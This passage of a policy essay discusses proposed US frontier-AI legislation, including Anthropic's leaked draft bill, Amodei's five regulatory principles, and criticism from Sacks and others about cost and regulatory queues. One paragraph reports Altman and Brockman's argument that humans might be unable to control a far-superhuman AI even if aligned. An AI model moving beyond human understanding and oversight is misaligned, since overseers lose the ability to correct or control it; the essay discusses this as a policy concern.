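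A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices leaked. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that under the bill, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. Requiring a court order would protect developers from a hasty or politically motivated official. But if the court took too long, customers could already be using the model, and if its weights had been released, nobody could recall it.

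The draft caused a dispute because it would also have overridden some state laws. thezvi criticises it for doing so without setting a very strong federal standard in return (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the language to leave the states a larger role. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

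That essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps build its successors, and pacing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before internal use, and before commercial release. Under the pacing principle, officials could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

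This goes well beyond the June proposal, which would have let the government act only against deployment. It would also address theft and internal use, which remain dangers when a developer only delays release. But officials would judge each model separately, whereas in Alaga and Schuett's scheme one failed test would also stop related work at other companies. A regulator with Amodei's proposed powers could come close to the same effect by checking every similar model after one failed.

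Altman had already said in September that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework, and *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he did not intend to wait for Congress before slowing down. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

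Their argument could justify delaying a model that had passed every safety test, because behavioural tests do not show whether people can still understand and oversee the model. Amodei's principles explain in more detail who would check models and what officials could do with the results. A law could combine the two by treating human understanding of a model as one of the safeguards that must keep up.

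Congress had passed none of this by December. Federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats would take control of both houses in January and wanted to act (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

### Who would gain, and what could go wrong

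David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competition. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that quotes him at length, adds that expensive rules could keep new companies out. That worry is reasonable, because if testing a model cost $24 million, as in the earlier example, it would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would take almost a quarter of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $100 million.

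Amodei's compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but a start-up would have to cross it to compete at the frontier. The government could pay for the tests or charge developers for them according to revenue. Either would protect competition without exempting dangerous models built by small developers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Anthropic's role, but for a different reason. He argues that a company that is ahead in AI development should not set the pace for everyone, and he favours regulation over letting the industry police itself. His objection applies more to a private agreement led by Anthropic than to a law, unless legislators simply adopt the company's draft.

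Sacks also predicts long queues. He calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences, and notes that aviation and drug regulators can take years to approve a product. For example, an agency that tests six models at a time and takes 60 days for each test can finish about 36 a year. If developers submit 50 in the first year, 14 will still be waiting at the end of it, and a model submitted then will wait almost five months for its test to begin.

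The agency could shorten the queue by testing only models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. Amodei also suggested in June that the government could license private organisations to test models, so that capacity could grow with demand. The government would have to inspect these organisations and should probably assign one to each developer, since testers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

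Officials will make mistakes even with enough testers. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written before a danger is clear can create useless paperwork while missing the real risks. For this reason, he supported only transparency laws until 2026. His June proposal would limit the government's blocking power to the four named dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

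One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter feared a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". A law could guard against this by requiring officials to publish the reason for a halt and the evidence needed to lift it, and giving the developer a quick court appeal. The halt could also lapse after a fixed period unless an independent evaluator confirmed that the danger remained. This would be much easier to defend for a model that officials could later withdraw than for one whose weights anyone could download.
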